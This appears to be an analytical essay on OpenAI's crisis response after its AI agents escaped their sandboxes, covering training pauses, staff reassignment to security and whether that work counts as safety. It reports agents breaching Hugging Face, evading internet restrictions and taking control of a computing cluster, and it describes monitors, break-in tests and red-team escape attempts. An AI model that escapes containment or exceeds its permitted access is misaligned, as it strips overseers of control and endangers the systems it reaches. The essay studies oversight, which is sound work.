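OpenAI has given much more detail about the computing work it paused than about the staff it reassigned. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued.

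OpenAI says it "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but doesn't say how many. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported a shift of resources toward safety. The most precise figure comes from one unnamed person cited in The Indian Express, who said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

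If this is true, it is redirection rather than relabeling. But the story doesn't include the number of engineers in that quarter or the planned length of their reassignment. OpenAI has since announced its "next internal security sprint", which suggests it plans security work in bursts. The pause may also have made it easier to move people, since engineers have less to do when training stops. Once training resumes, their managers will want them back. Myers found that targeted grants changed what scientists worked on for only a few years, and a company could reverse a reassignment much sooner.

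Some of the new work has good evidence behind it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used the same instructions and supporting software as the public version of ChatGPT. The model was the same in both cases, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. But OpenAI already had these protections and hadn't used them in its internal tests. It had a backlog of known safeguards to put in place, which is ideal work for engineers new to safety.

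OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test was easier than a real emergency because the company already knew what had happened. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported in September that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. In the new incident, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

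The second escape was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the extra effort still hadn't secured the boundary it was meant to protect. OpenAI responded with another pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter measures in November. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release.

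### Whether security engineering is safety work

Security engineering can mean keeping AI agents inside a sandbox, keeping thieves out of a company, or building security tools to sell. Sandboxing is safety work by almost any definition, because it aims directly at preventing harm from AI. It can also produce differential safety progress, since a stronger sandbox makes a model less dangerous without making it more capable.

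Preventing theft is partly safety work, because a criminal who stole a powerful model could remove its safeguards. Protecting the model therefore matters to everyone, while protecting notes about future products mainly helps OpenAI stay ahead of its competitors. The production engineers may have done some of both, since many of the warnings Reuters described were about outsiders stealing information.

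OpenAI also wants to sell cybersecurity. Two articles in The Information, *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* and *OpenAI's Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*, describe a major push into the field. On September 3, about two weeks after announcing its first pause, the company hosted 300 security leaders at its headquarters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected Brockman to announce wider access to its tools for critical infrastructure.

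Brockman defends this business by arguing that defenders can use the same AI model as attackers to find flaws in their own software and fix them first. This is a real benefit, and OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. But training a model to find flaws is also capabilities research in one of the areas where OpenAI considers its models most dangerous. In August it said that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. The business's effect on safety depends on whether defenders can repair their systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

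A company can profit from a real improvement in safety, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, so the commercial motive doesn't by itself make the work safetywashing. Researchers could get better evidence by running the same agents in the old and new sandboxes and counting how many escape from each. For the commercial tools, they could measure how quickly customers fix the flaws the tools find and how much the tools help a simulated attacker.

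OpenAI could also publish how many hours the reassigned engineers spent on its research clusters, on protecting company secrets and on products. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the pivot was safety work. A growing security business could reduce internal safety work, because it would need many of the same engineers. They would still be working on security, so a headcount might not show the change.

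### Conditions under which a crisis pivot adds effort

A crisis pivot is most likely to add useful work if the tasks are already defined. A company could keep a list of work to assign in an emergency, such as finding impossible test questions, separating research computers from the internet or extending monitoring to systems that lack it. Each task would need a measure of success, as the COVID-19 trial RECOVERY had in deaths within 28 days. Newcomers could then start within days, and managers would find it harder to count people as safety staff when only their titles had changed. Problems without a clear test, such as whether a model will deceive its developers in the future, would remain mostly with experienced researchers.

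Companies also need to plan for supervision. If each newcomer takes 20% of an experienced researcher's time, as in the earlier example, one researcher can train at most five people, and only by giving up all other work. A company that expected to move 100 people would therefore need at least 20 supervisors, and would have to decide in advance which of their projects could wait. It could reduce the burden by training some engineers in safety before a crisis, so that they could return to safety work quickly and teach others. It would also need clear rules on who must be told about a warning, since OpenAI's late-May observations didn't reach the leaders who could have used them.

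Independent reviewers could check whether the new work is genuine, but only if the company doesn't restrict what they examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That period excluded the first message-board entry, dated May 12, and the events of July 19, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

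A similar limit on a review of a crisis pivot could hide the most important facts, such as what people did before they moved and whether they stayed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could require companies to record these facts. But a body the companies create and control would have the same reasons as its members to be generous about what counts as safety work. Reviewers would need to choose which projects to examine, see the staff's earlier work, and publish their findings without the company's approval.
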